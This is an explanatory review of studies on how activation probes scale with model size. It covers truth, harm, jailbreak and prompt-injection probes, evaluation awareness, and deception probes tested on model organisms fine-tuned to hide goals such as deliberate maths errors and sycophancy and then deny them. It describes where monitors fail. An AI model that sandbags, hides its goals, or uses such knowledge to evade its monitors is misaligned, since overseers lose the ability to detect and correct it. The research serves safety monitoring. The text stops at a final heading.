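Larger models take more computing resources, so a researcher needs to know how much better a probe would work on one. In an early study from 2024, Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes to read places and times from the activations of Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. According to Wu and Wei, the probes did better on the larger models. Three sizes of one model family can show that probes improve with size, but not how fast they improve in general or whether the improvement continues in even larger models.

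Wu and Wei's October 2026 study addresses both questions with far more data. They probed 20 base models from five families on six tasks, using two kinds of probe and between 32 and one million labels. Probe error fell with model size in every family and on every task, and two short formulas describe the decrease fairly well.

### Six tasks and two probes

Wu and Wei built new datasets because the public ones couldn't show gradual improvement. On seven of 14 public safety datasets, one of their probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.90 with only 32 labels. None of the 14 had enough data to go beyond about 32,000 labels.

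Each new dataset consists of matched pairs, in which two texts differ only in the words that decide the label:

- Truth: a true fact and a false one, as described earlier.
- Sycophancy: a user states one of these facts and the assistant agrees. The label is whether the assistant has agreed with something false.
- Policy violation: the same content appears once with a rule that it breaks and once with a rule that it doesn't.
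- General harm: Anthropic's model Claude wrote a harmful request and a harmless twin. For instance, one asks which printer makes passable twenty-pound notes, and the other asks the same about stage money.
- Jailbreak: the harm pairs appear inside text meant to get round a model's safety training, or in a simple code.
- Prompt injection: the harm pairs appear inside data that an AI agent might read, such as an email or a web page.

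The last-token probe is the plain linear probe described earlier. The all-layer probe scores each token, smooths the scores along the text, and takes the highest. Wu and Wei trained both probes with ten different numbers of labels, three times each with different random draws.

### Error and model size

With a million labels on the truth task, the all-layer probe's error fell from 0.18 on Qwen2.5-0.5B to 0.056 on Qwen2.5-72B. If both error and size are on logarithmic scales, the results for the seven Qwen2.5 models lie close to a straight line,

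log E = log A − α log N,

where N is the number of parameters in billions. This is the same as the power law

E(N) = A · N^(−α).

A is the predicted error at one billion parameters, and α sets how fast the error falls. Wu and Wei's fit gives A = 0.15 and α = 0.22, and no model is more than 0.012 from the line. Each doubling of model size multiplies the error by 2^(−0.22), or about 0.86.

Probe error falls steadily but slowly as models grow. Going from 7 to 70 billion parameters, the whole mid-sized range, cuts it by about 40%, and halving it takes a model roughly 25 times as large.

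Probes may work better on larger models because those models have more layers to read. Wu and Wei tested this on three pairs of models that differ in size but have the same number of layers, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B, which both have 28. Across the six tasks, the error on the larger model was typically about 30% lower, as the size law predicts. Replacing the linear last-token probe with a small neural network made almost no difference. The improvement therefore seems to come from the property being easier to read in the larger model's activations, not from a more powerful probe.

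### Error and the number of labels

E(N) is the error floor, the lowest error that a probe can reach on a model of size N with plenty of labels. With fewer labels, the error is higher. Wu and Wei's second formula describes how it comes down:

1. With no labels, a probe can only guess, so its error is 0.5.
2. With very many labels, its error is close to E(N). The distance it can cover is therefore 0.5 − E(N).
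3. Let D₀ be the number of labels at which the probe has covered half of that distance. After D labels, the share still to cover is D₀/(D + D₀). This is 1 with no labels, one half at D₀, and close to 0 with very many.
4. Wu and Wei fitted D₀ separately for each Qwen2.5 model. It fell from about 8,200 labels at 0.5 billion parameters to about 240 at 72 billion, roughly in proportion to 1/√N. They therefore set D₀ = B/√N, where B is the same for every size in the family.

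Putting these together gives

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B/(B + D√N),

with B = 3,400 for the truth task on Qwen2.5.

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 labels. For a model with 0.5 billion parameters, E(N) is 0.175 and D√N is 707, so the share still to cover is 3,400/4,107, or 0.83. The predicted error is 0.175 + 0.325 × 0.83, or about 0.44, which is barely better than guessing. For a model with 72 billion parameters, E(N) is 0.059 and D√N is 8,485, so the share falls to 0.29 and the predicted error is 0.059 + 0.441 × 0.29, or about 0.18.

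The table gives the same calculation for all seven sizes, next to the number of labels that the probe actually needed to bring its error down to 0.20:

| Qwen2.5 size | Predicted floor | Predicted error with 1,000 labels | Labels needed for an error of 0.20 (measured) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.17 | 0.44 | 310,000 |
| 1.5B | 0.14 | 0.40 | 11,000 |
| 3B | 0.12 | 0.37 | 3,100 |
| 7B | 0.10 | 0.32 | 6,200 |
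| 14B | 0.08 | 0.28 | 2,100 |
| 32B | 0.07 | 0.23 | 4,700 |
| 72B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 480 |

The measured label counts vary much less regularly with model size than the formula predicts. The 7B model needed twice as many labels as the 3B model, and the 32B model needed more than twice as many as the 14B. For the 32B model, the formula predicts about 1,400 labels, less than a third of the number it needed. The formula overestimates the number for the 72B model, whose error was already down to 0.15 at around 790 labels. Over all 70 measurements on Qwen2.5, the formula is typically off by 0.03 and at worst by 0.115.

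The square root is also a rough compromise. It means quadrupling a model's size has the same effect on the share still to cover as doubling the number of labels. When Wu and Wei fitted the power of N separately for each family, using the all-layer probe on the truth task, it ranged from 0.11 for Ministral-3 to 0.64 for Qwen3.5. A single power fitted to all five families was 0.47. Leaving size out of the label term makes the fit clearly worse, so larger models seem to need fewer labels, but the exact rate is uncertain.

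The last-token probe follows the same size law, but its error falls more gradually as labels increase, so Wu and Wei gave its label formula one more constant. The last-token probe works better when labels are scarce. With 32 labels on the 72B model, its AUROC was 0.28 higher than the all-layer probe's. With a million labels, the all-layer probe's AUROC was 0.08 higher on the 0.5B model but less than 0.005 higher on the 32B and 72B models, so a researcher who can run a large model loses very little by using the last-token probe, which is the simplest.

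### Predicting the next model

Wu and Wei tested whether a probe's performance on a larger model can be predicted from smaller ones. They fitted the size law to the three or more smallest models in a family and predicted the error floor of the next larger model. The prediction was within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of 72 cases, and within 0.05 in 97%. A straight line through the two largest models in the fit was within 0.02 in 54% of cases.

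An error of 0.02 can be large when the true value is 0.05, and neighbouring models often have similar scores. Wu and Wei therefore also compared the law with simply guessing that the next model will do as well as the last. The law's predictions were within 25% of the true error in 72% of cases, compared with 49% for the simple guess.

The 72% figures apply only to the largest number of labels. For whole learning curves, from 32 labels up, only 47% of predictions were within 0.02. The prediction is therefore a rough guide for a researcher with a few hundred labels, a common number in probing studies.

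In a harder test with a larger jump in model size, the size law was fitted to only the 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B models. It predicted the floors of the 32B and 72B models to within 0.02 in 68% of 22 cases, while assuming no improvement over the 3B model was that accurate in 23%. This is good evidence that the floor keeps falling steadily up to 72 billion parameters.

The laws can also help a researcher choose between probes. For Qwen2.5-32B, they predicted that the all-layer probe would overtake the last-token probe at 9,300 labels, and it did at 9,100.

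### More labels or a larger model

A researcher whose probe isn't accurate enough can collect more labels or move to a larger model. Wu and Wei compare these options by compute, measured as parameters (in billions) times labels. In one example, the probe on Qwen2.5-7B has an error of about 0.14 and the target is 0.13. The laws predict that reaching the target takes 14,900 labels with the 7B model, for a compute of about 113,000, and 7,230 labels with the 14B model, for about 107,000. The 14B model should therefore need less compute, and the measurements match this prediction.

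Wu and Wei tested the method on 45 such choices. The laws correctly predicted the cheaper option in 33 of them, or 73%. The best competing rule, which moves to a larger model once extra labels stop helping, was right in 26. Wu and Wei only counted cases where one option cost at least twice as much as the other, so the test leaves out close calls.

The cost measure leaves out the price of labels, which may well be the largest expense. In the example, even if each text were 500 tokens long, running either model over its labelled texts would take about five minutes on one fast GPU. The 7B model needs 7,670 more labels, which even at one cent each would cost $77, far more than the computing would. At realistic label prices, the larger model will often be the better choice if the researcher already has the hardware to run it. Wu and Wei point out that a team can replace their cost measure with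 its own prices.

Sometimes adding labels isn't enough to reach a target error. On the truth task, none of the Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 7B got below an error of 0.10, even with a million labels. A researcher can use the error floor to predict whether a target is out of reach, and this prediction was correct in 80 of 84 checks on Qwen2.5.

### How much depends on the family

The same doubling of size helps much more in some families than in others. These are the results for the all-layer probe on the truth task, with the last column calculated from the fitted slopes:

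| Family | Number of sizes | Largest size ÷ smallest | Error multiplied by, per doubling | Growth needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 4 | 12 | 0.76 | 5.5 times |
| Gemma-4 | 4 | 6.1 | 0.79 | 8 times |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 147 | 0.86 | 25 times |
| OLMo-3 | 2 | 4.4 | 0.89 | 54 times |
| Ministral-3 | 3 | 3.6 | 0.93 | nearly 800 times |

The extreme values are probably partly due to chance. When Wu and Wei fitted the law to only two neighbouring sizes of Qwen2.5, α ranged from −0.08 to 0.57. The negative value means that the larger model in one pair had the higher error. With four neighbouring sizes, the range narrowed to 0.17 to 0.25. The slopes for OLMo-3 and Ministral-3 are within the range that such small samples of Qwen2.5 produce, so these two families may not really differ from it. The slopes for Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 are steeper than this kind of chance variation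 would explain.

Choosing a newer model family can reduce probe error as much as choosing a larger model. On the fitted line for Qwen3.5, the 9B model has an error of about 0.055, almost the same as the 0.056 that Wu and Wei measured on Qwen2.5-72B. Individual Qwen3.5 models are up to 0.018 from the line, so the match is approximate. Even so, someone who picks an old 72B model to get better probes could probably do about as well with a recent model one-eighth its size.

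The task matters too. On Qwen2.5, α is 0.41 for general harm and sycophancy but only 0.16 for policy violation. On Gemma-4, α for policy violation is 0.04, so each doubling cuts the error by 3%. Wu and Wei suspect that the labels for this task are noisier because they come from a mix of human votes, category lists and language models.

### Reasons for caution

Probes may improve with model size on the truth task partly because larger models know more facts. The task covers both famous and obscure subjects, and a probe has little to detect if the model never learned the fact. The sycophancy task provides a partial check because it includes only facts that a 0.5B Qwen2.5 model judged correctly. Error fell even faster with size on that task, so knowledge is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

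However, the filter was weak, and many pairs may have passed it by luck. About 72,000 of 576,000 pairs (12%) passed, while a model that answered yes or no at random would judge both statements in a pair correctly 25% of the time.

Synthetic pairs also differ from the text a monitor processes in use. Real harmful requests don't come with matching harmless versions, and the three harm datasets all use text that Claude wrote. Some words remained more common in either the harmful or the harmless texts. Even after Wu and Wei corrected the worst imbalances, about 7,400 more of the roughly 520,000 pairs had "never" only in the harmful text than had it only in the harmless text. With a million labels, a probe can learn many small cues like this.

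The high-stakes probes of McKenzie and colleagues, which didn't rely on matched pairs at test time, offer a rough comparison. Their results on the 8B and 70B Llama models give an α of about 0.14, a slower fall than on Qwen2.5 but within the range of Wu and Wei's families. Two models are too few to confirm a power law, but the results suggest that the benefit of size isn't limited to matched pairs.

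The laws are also based on dense base models. Wu and Wei checked post-trained and mixture-of-experts models only on the truth task and only with the last-token probe.

Wei helped introduce the all-layer probe and works at Anthropic, which uses probes to monitor its models and benefits if probes are predictable. But the study uses models that anyone can download, so other groups can check the results, and it reports where the simpler probe does better. An independent replication on naturally occurring text would best address both concerns.

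### Grammar and problem difficulty

Two other studies measured the effect of size on different properties. In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models* (July 2026), Li and Kim tested whether probes can distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in 25 models, from 14 million to 14 billion parameters. Their probe is even simpler than Wu and Wei's. Its direction is the difference between the average activation for grammatical sentences and the average for ungrammatical ones.

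This probe was trained on examples from linguistics papers and a textbook, then tested on 67 datasets that each cover one kind of error, such as a verb that doesn't agree with its subject. It counted as successful on a dataset if it was reliably better, by at least five percentage points, than a probe trained on shuffled labels. The success rate ranged from 13.4% of datasets on Pythia-14M to 94.0% on Qwen3-14B.

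The probes might only detect unlikely sentences, since ungrammatical text is usually rare. To test this, Li and Kim trained some probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. No model's average accuracy fell by more than 3.2 percentage points, so the probes must mostly respond to something other than probability.

In a further experiment, they trained a separate probe on each of 40 datasets and tested it on all 40. Model size explained 59% of the variation in success between models when the probe read the end of the sentence, and 51.5% when it read the words where the error appears. The best end-of-sentence score, 94.4%, came from Llama-3.1-8B, although the study included larger models with 12, 13 and 14 billion parameters.

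Li and Kim's set-up probably exaggerates the effect of model size, because they probed only the final layer. Wu and Wei found that the final layer was never the best one for their last-token probe on Qwen2.5, and that the choice of layer mattered most in small models. Using the best layer lowered the error by 0.085 on the 1.5B model but by only 0.018 on the 72B. Choosing the layer separately for each model would therefore have improved Li and Kim's results most on small models.

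The effect of size is much weaker in the problem-difficulty study by Lugoloobi and Russell. They fitted a power law relating model size to 1 − ρ, where ρ is the rank correlation between the probe's predictions and the true difficulty ratings. The exponent was 0.066 for programming problems, 0.045 for competition mathematics and 0.020 for school-level word problems. Doubling the model's size cuts 1 − ρ by about 4%, 3% and 1% respectively. Size explained 40% of the variation in the logarithm of 1 − ρ for competition mathematics and 12% for the word problems.

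In these results, the choice of model family can matter more than size. On competition mathematics, the probe scored 0.871 on Qwen3-4B and 0.868 on the base version of Llama-3.1-70B. On programming problems, it scored 0.734 on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct but only 0.698 on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model 24 times as large. Size still helped within the Llama family, where the score rose from 0.757 at 8B to 0.811 at 70B.

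The source of the labels may explain part of the difference between tasks. The ratings for programming and competition mathematics come from human performance, while those for the word problems come from how often other language models solved them. Lugoloobi and Russell suggest that models represent human difficulty more consistently. Their study also used only 400 training problems for each probe. If difficulty probes improve with more data even roughly as truth probes do, 400 is too few to get near the error floor, and the exponents are weak evidence of how good a probe could become with more data.

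### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. It matters for safety because a model that recognises a test might behave well only during the test. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) claims that this ability follows a power law in model size, based on probes in 15 models from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters.

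The researchers used 203 prompts contrasting testing with deployment from an earlier study. One asks the model whether it is aware that it is being evaluated, with "Yes" and "No" as options A and B. At each layer, they used the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of prompt as the probe. They then scored each layer's probe on 400 prompts from another dataset and kept the best layer for each model.

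The evidence for a power law is thin. The paper gives no exponent and no measure of how well the law fits, only a smoothed trend line. The researchers left the Qwen models out of the main analysis, citing unusual results and suspected exposure to test data, but they also report that the Qwen scores did not rise with size. Excluding a family that breaks the law makes it much weaker than one that holds for every family. The paper identifies only ten models by name and size in the remaining four families.

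Their measure of success has two further problems. It is the distance of the AUROC from 0.5 in either direction, so an AUROC of 0.2 counts as much as one of 0.8, and a probe that consistently mistakes ordinary requests for tests would look like a success. This distance also can't exceed 0.5, so a rising power law must break down at some model size. Wu and Wei avoid the second problem by measuring the remaining error, which can keep shrinking.

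It is also doubtful that the probe measures awareness. Test questions tend to have lettered options and formal instructions that ordinary requests lack, so a probe could separate the two by format alone. Two results in the paper suggest this. For GPT-OSS-20B, the score was much higher with the standard chat template than with either of two alternatives, although only the formatting around the prompt had changed. In Gemma-3-27B, the probe worked best at the third layer, which is very early for something as abstract as recognising a test.

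A better experiment would vary format and purpose separately. Researchers could write the same benchmark question as a formal multiple-choice item and as a casual message, then do the same with real user requests. If the probe's score followed the format, the probe would be detecting prompt style. If it still separated tests from real requests within each format, the case for awareness would be stronger. Even then, the result would show only that a probe can decode the distinction, not that the distinction affects the model's behaviour, so the paper's suggestion that its law could forecast deceptive behaviour goes well beyond its evidence.

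The score may still rise with size in most model families. Probes detect many properties better in larger models, and prompt format could easily be one of them.

### A test beyond 72 billion parameters

Wu and Wei's data stop at 72 billion parameters. Most larger open-weight models are mixture-of-experts models, which complicate the comparison because their total and active parameter counts differ. But Llama 3.1 405B is dense, and Meta has released related base models with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. A researcher could fit both laws to the four smaller models, publish a prediction for the 405B model, and then train probes on that model. The 1B and 3B models come from the later Llama 3.2 release, so the researcher would first need to check that all four smaller models lie close to one line.

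The test needs a stricter standard than being within 0.02. If Llama had the same constants as Qwen2.5, the size law would predict an error of 0.059 at 70 billion parameters and 0.040 at 405 billion. A prediction of no improvement would then be off by only 0.019 and would pass. The relative change is more informative, since the law predicts that the error will fall by about a third.

Running the 405B model on the truth task alone, with a million training statements and 36,000 test statements of about 40 tokens each, would take only roughly 23 GPU-hours at the fast rate assumed earlier, or perhaps ten times that with a simple script. The jailbreak and prompt-injection texts are longer and would take more. Including all six tasks would still be best, because any one model can be above or below its line by chance. If the error fell by about the predicted share on most tasks, the laws would hold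 to at least 405 billion parameters. If it stayed at the level of the 70B model, the benefit of size would have stopped somewhere between 70 and 405 billion parameters.

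## Whether deception probes hold up in more capable models

Probe error fell with model size on all six of Wu and Wei's tasks, but none of those tasks tests whether a model believes what it says. Deception is harder to probe for. A probe with a good average score can catch nearly every lie that a model tells on instruction and still miss the lies of a model that has learned to hide something, which is the failure that matters most. Until 2026, most of the evidence came from models no more capable than Llama 3.3 70B. A weak result on the closed model Claude 3.5 Haiku had also raised the suspicion that probes get worse as models become more capable.

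### What counts as a lie

Cooney and colleagues define a false answer as a lie only if the model believes otherwise. A model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green may still represent the sky as blue, but it may instead now represent it as green, or have learned to say "green" as a reflex. A test that labels every false statement as a lie will record a miss whenever a probe doesn't flag one of the last two cases.

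A model's beliefs are hard to establish. Evidence for a belief can come from the model's written reasoning, its behavior in unrelated tasks, its activations, or how it got the information, for instance from a system prompt. Cooney and colleagues consider none of these sufficient alone. They also point out that proving a model secretly believes something is already a form of lie detection, so researchers can only build tests from lies that some method can already catch.

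Sometimes the correct answer is itself in doubt. One public test set labels a wrong answer to a question about hazardous knowledge as a lie if the model answers the same question correctly in harmless contexts. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key, and it disagreed with the key in 34% of the samples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest.

A short calculation shows how much such errors matter. If a share ε of the labelled lies are not lies, and the probe scores them like honest answers, then

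measured AUROC = (1 − ε) × true AUROC + ε × 0.5.

With ε = 0.3, a perfect probe would appear to have an AUROC of only 0.85.

### Prompted lies in 31 models

Cooney and colleagues built a test set called Varied Deception for lies told on instruction. They took trivia questions, kept those that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, and asked each again under two system prompts, one encouraging honesty and one encouraging lying. The lying prompts used motives such as pressure, role-play and direct instruction, and half included an instruction to keep up the lie if challenged. The final set has about 5,000 samples per model.

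They tested four detectors:

- The Apollo probe, published by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research in 2025, reads one layer. Its training texts are short facts under system prompts that encourage honesty or deception, and its score is the average over the tokens of the answer.
- The Did-You-Lie (DYL) probe is their own. They ask the model whether it lied in its last message, and the probe reads the activation at the model's "yes" or "no".
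- The unrelated-questions classifier asks 50 yes/no questions that have nothing to do with the lie. It uses the model's output probabilities for "yes" and "no", so it isn't an activation probe.
- The reasoning judge is another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro. It reads the written reasoning and the answer, but not the system prompt, and rates its confidence that the model lied.

All four did better on more capable models. Across 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, the rank correlation between balanced accuracy and capability was between 0.41 and 0.71. Capability here means the Artificial Analysis index, not the number of parameters, and the two can differ a lot:

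| Model | Index | Apollo | DYL | Unrelated questions | Reasoning judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 14 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 27 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 39 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 42 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.98 |

The Apollo probe's average balanced accuracy rises from 0.79 on the ten models with an index below 20 to 0.88 on the eleven with an index of 42 or more. Individual models don't follow this trend closely. Kimi K2.6 has the highest index of all 31 models, but the probe does no better on it than on Llama 3.3 70B and worse than on Qwen3.5-4B. Within the Gemma 4 family, the Apollo probe improves steadily from the smallest model to the largest (0.79 to 0.95), while DYL does worst on the largest.

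The judge's correlation with capability may partly reflect whether a model gives it any reasoning to read. The judge scored 0.60 or less on only four models, Llama 3.3 70B and three older Gemma models, and none of them writes out its reasoning before answering.

### The correction to the Apollo result

The Apollo probe's reported detection rate of at least 96%, with 1% false alarms, fell to 73.2% on a role-playing dataset when Cooney and colleagues corrected its alarm threshold. The released code had set the threshold so that 1% of individual tokens exceeded it, rather than 1% of honest responses.

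This could set the threshold too low, for example, when responses differ in length. Suppose 98 honest responses have 100 tokens each and score near 0.1, while two have only 10 tokens and score near 0.8. The two short responses are 2% of the responses but only 0.2% of the tokens, so the pooled method would put the threshold near 0.1, while the correct method would put it near 0.8. A lower threshold catches more lies but pushes the false alarm rate above the stated 1%.

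The correction leaves the probe's AUROC unchanged, so it isn't evidence against probing larger models. But a monitor needs a threshold, and Apollo's researchers had noted that theirs was unstable. A small change, such as reading a different layer, could greatly affect how many lies the probe caught.

### Models trained to lie

A prompted lie leaves an instruction to lie in the model's context. A model with a hidden goal from training would have no such instruction, so Cooney and colleagues also trained 13 model organisms, covering seven hidden behaviours, on Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B. One gives uncritical praise when the user seems to be an Anthropic researcher. Another deliberately gets maths questions wrong in English but not in other languages. The recipe was:

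1. Write a system prompt that describes the hidden behaviour and tells the model to deny it.
2. Collect the model's reasoning and answers to about 2,000 questions under this prompt, and have GPT-5.5 make small corrections.
3. Remove the system prompt and fine-tune the model on the results.

The organisms reason openly about their hidden behaviour but deny it in their answers. Cooney and colleagues dropped any response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. They then trained the probes and the unrelated-questions classifier afresh on each organism's own activations or outputs, and still all three did much worse than on prompted lies. These are the medians:

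| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| DYL | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The reasoning judge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the comparison favours it because the filter kept only lies that are visible in the reasoning.

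The Apollo probe's collapse is partly a threshold problem. Its balanced accuracy is 0.52, almost chance, yet it still scores a random lie above a random honest answer three times in four. Its ranking has got worse, but the threshold, which Cooney and colleagues set on ordinary requests, now barely separates lies from honest answers.

Mistaken labels could also explain some of the loss. By the formula above, DYL's AUROC would fall from 0.87 to 0.75 with no change in the probe if about a third of the labelled lies weren't lies. To explain the Apollo probe's loss, the share would have to be about 39%, and for the unrelated-questions classifier about 72%, which is hard to believe after filtering.

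An experiment by Cooney and colleagues helps explain the failure. Two of their organisms hold a hidden belief about the user's sex. The researchers gave the ordinary Qwen3.5-27B the original system prompt, so that it had the same secret without fine-tuning. The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy was at chance (0.5) on this version too, with an AUROC of 0.68. Its failure on this behaviour therefore doesn't come from training the model to lie. The probe had learned from false statements about the world, and it seems not to detect this kind of denial.

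DYL did well on the prompted version, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so fine-tuning is the likelier cause of its drop. Fine-tuning may have made the lie harder to detect in the activations, or it may have taught the model to deny the secret by reflex, which would be less of a lie and so give the probe less to detect.

Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support a claim such as "this model does not hold this goal" with 95% confidence, though they may still be useful alongside other auditing tools. Every model organism has 27 billion parameters, so the results can't show whether trained lies become easier or harder to detect as models grow, which Cooney and colleagues list as an open question.

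### Style shifts in Gemma 3

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) appeared to find probes failing because of model size. Kumar trained linear probes on Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, using factual questions asked once with a system prompt to answer honestly and once with a prompt to answer falsely. When tested on data similar to the training data, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 at every size.

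Kumar then told the models to answer in one of eight styles, such as a pirate, a robot or a poet. The average AUROC across the styles was 0.652 for the 1B model, 0.759 for 4B, 0.609 for 12B and 0.485 for 27B. Kumar's explanation is that larger models follow style instructions more faithfully, which overwrites the surface features the probe had learned to use.

In a second experiment, Kumar added four of the styles to the probes' training data for the 4B and 27B models and tested the probes on the other four. The average AUROC on the unseen styles was 0.979 at 4B and 0.983 at 27B, so it no longer fell with model size. Kumar concludes that the earlier decline came entirely from narrow training data.

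The numbers don't fully support that attribution. In the second experiment, even the probes trained without the extra styles scored 0.916 and 0.921 on the same four styles, so most of the 27B model's recovery didn't come from the varied data. Kumar attributes the difference to switching from layer 27 to layer 34 for that model. The varied data added about 0.06 at both sizes. The decline seems to come from the set-up rather than model size, but the choice of layer may have mattered more than the training data.

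A more basic problem is that these probes appear to respond to the deceptive prompt rather than to false answers. In 29 to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model had ignored the instruction and given the correct answer. The probes scored these examples about as high as the real falsehoods. At 27B, the AUROC was 1.000 for false answers and 0.998 for correct ones. If the probes were detecting false answers, the formula above would limit their overall AUROC to between 0.80 and 0.86, but their scores were nearly perfect.

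Such a probe could still flag a model that is operating under instructions to deceive, but there is no reason to expect it to work on a model without such instructions. The rising scores on Varied Deception are open to the same doubt, because the honest and dishonest samples there also have different system prompts. The scores may rise simply because more capable models represent their instructions more clearly.

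The probes also transferred poorly between kinds of deception. Kumar used two other datasets, one of deceptive role-play and one in which the model contradicts its own estimated belief. The average AUROC across the six ways of training on one dataset and testing on another was between about 0.42 and 0.58 at every model size, and was lowest at 27B. Some scores were far below 0.5, meaning the probe tended to rank lies as more honest than honest answers.

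### Borrowed words and the model's own

The most important test would compare lies a model tells on instruction with lies it tells spontaneously. In their work on lie detectors in preference learning, Hollinsworth and colleagues made a related comparison on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They compared truthful and deceptive answers from other sources, mainly stronger models, with answers from the model under test. Prompts had elicited that model's lies too, so the comparison did not test spontaneous lying.

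A larger model did not make up for a mismatch between the answers used to train the probe and those used to test it. When the probe was trained on answers the model had not written and tested on the model's own, false alarms rose sharply at both 8B and 70B. On the 8B model, at the settings that catch the most lies, the probe flagged more than half of the truthful answers. The reverse mismatch reduced performance much more at 70B than at 8B. When the model wrote both sets of answers, the 70B probe kept its false alarm rate low up to a detection rate of 90%.

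### The reply from FAR.AI

The strongest challenge to the pessimistic results came in October 2026 from FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier probes failed because they were too simple and were trained on too little data. They built a training set of 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, with an estimated 0.74% of labels wrong. Nearly all the falsehoods contradict a well-known fact or something earlier in the transcript, so the labels don't depend on a particular model's beliefs.

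Their most flexible probe, the axial probe, is a small transformer that reads six layers and every token of the last exchange. To test a denial, they add the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and run the probe twice, once with the answer "Yes." filled in and once with "No." The final score is

score with "Yes." − score with "No.",

which cancels anything in the conversation that raises both scores equally.

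They tested this probe on the seven hidden behaviours of Cooney and colleagues, using only the Qwen3.6-27B versions, and on an eighth organism of their own, with the written reasoning removed. The organisms denied both goals they had and goals they didn't have, and the probe had to tell the false denials from the true ones. For comparison, the table includes a self-report score, which measures how strongly the model's output probabilities lean towards admitting the lie.

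| Hidden behaviour | AUROC, axial probe | AUROC, self-report | Lies the probe caught at 2% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes a cloud company (new) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% |
| Animal welfare agenda | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% |
| Praise for Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% |
| Invented citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% |
| Self-promotion | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% |
| Believes the user is male | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% |
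| Believes the user is female | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Deliberate maths errors | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% |

These results are far better than chance, and they show that a probe trained mostly on ordinary falsehoods can recognise a model's denial that it has a hidden goal. But the probe is still some way from being a usable alarm, since it catches a median of 40% of lies at a 2% false alarm rate. The self-report score, which needs output probabilities but no activations, has the same median AUROC as the probe, 0.91.

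In a separate comparison that included the written reasoning, the axial probe had a median AUROC of 0.94, against 0.75 for DYL. To find out why, Hollinsworth and colleagues tested single-layer linear probes trained on the same large dataset. Their median AUROC ranged from 0.74 to 0.86, depending on the layer. Compared with the best layer's probe, the axial probe's greater expressiveness accounts for roughly half of the 0.19 gap, while at the worst layer the large dataset gave a linear probe no advantage over DYL. The two evaluations also used different questions and different honest answers, and the FAR.AI team hasn't separated these effects from the effect of the data.

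### Model size in the FAR.AI results

All eight organisms have 27 billion parameters, so the comparison of sizes comes from two other tests. The first uses multiple-choice questions that a model answers the same way ten times out of ten. The researchers then add a hint pointing to a different answer. If the model switches without mentioning the hint, they count its answer as a falsehood. The second uses 90 politically sensitive questions on which models from Chinese developers often give false answers. This test is the closest any of the four studies comes to spontaneous lying, since the researchers didn't train the models to lie. A judge model decides which answers are false, but nobody checks what the tested model believes in each case.

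On both tests, probes were weakest on the smallest models and improved little with size beyond that. The axial probe scored near the maximum on the hint test from Qwen3.5-9B up to the 397-billion-parameter version. On the political questions, every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the 2B. On Qwen3.5-2B, the axial probe's usual threshold also flagged most honest answers to the political questions.

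Simpler probes had more trouble with Kimi K3, by far the largest model. With a threshold set for 5% false alarms on the training data, the axial probe caught all of the model's false political answers and flagged no honest ones, while the simpler linear probes caught only 17% of the false answers. The linear probes' AUROC was still very high, so the problem was again the threshold. This suggests that a probe design adequate at 27 billion parameters may need a new threshold, or a more flexible replacement, on a much larger model.

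### The organism that may not be lying

The FAR.AI probe did worst on the organism that makes deliberate maths errors. The FAR.AI team suspects that the model doesn't represent itself as having this goal when someone only asks about it. As evidence, they report that an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, also did worst on this organism, catching only 6% of its lies at a 2% false alarm rate. The probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when a maths question and the organism's own wrong answer came earlier in the conversation.

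Cooney and colleagues had reason to think the opposite. On maths problems unlike those in its training, this organism reasoned about underperforming 94% of the time, the best transfer of any organism they tested. Both findings can be true if the goal is active while the model does maths and inactive otherwise. The FAR.AI team's own organism shows that this can happen. It promotes a cloud company only when the system prompt marks the user as an enterprise customer. The probe separated its denials from honest answers almost perfectly for those users, but the AUROC was 0.75 for free users, where the model has no such goal.

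The maths experiment isn't conclusive, though. The conversation now contained a real example of the hidden behaviour in the lying cases but not in the honest ones, so the probe may have reacted to the wrong maths answer rather than to a belief. Explaining a probe's misses by saying that the model wasn't lying is also risky, because the probe can't be shown to be wrong if its own output is used to correct the labels. The oracle is some protection against this, but it uses the same activations as the probe.

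### Separating size, data and labels

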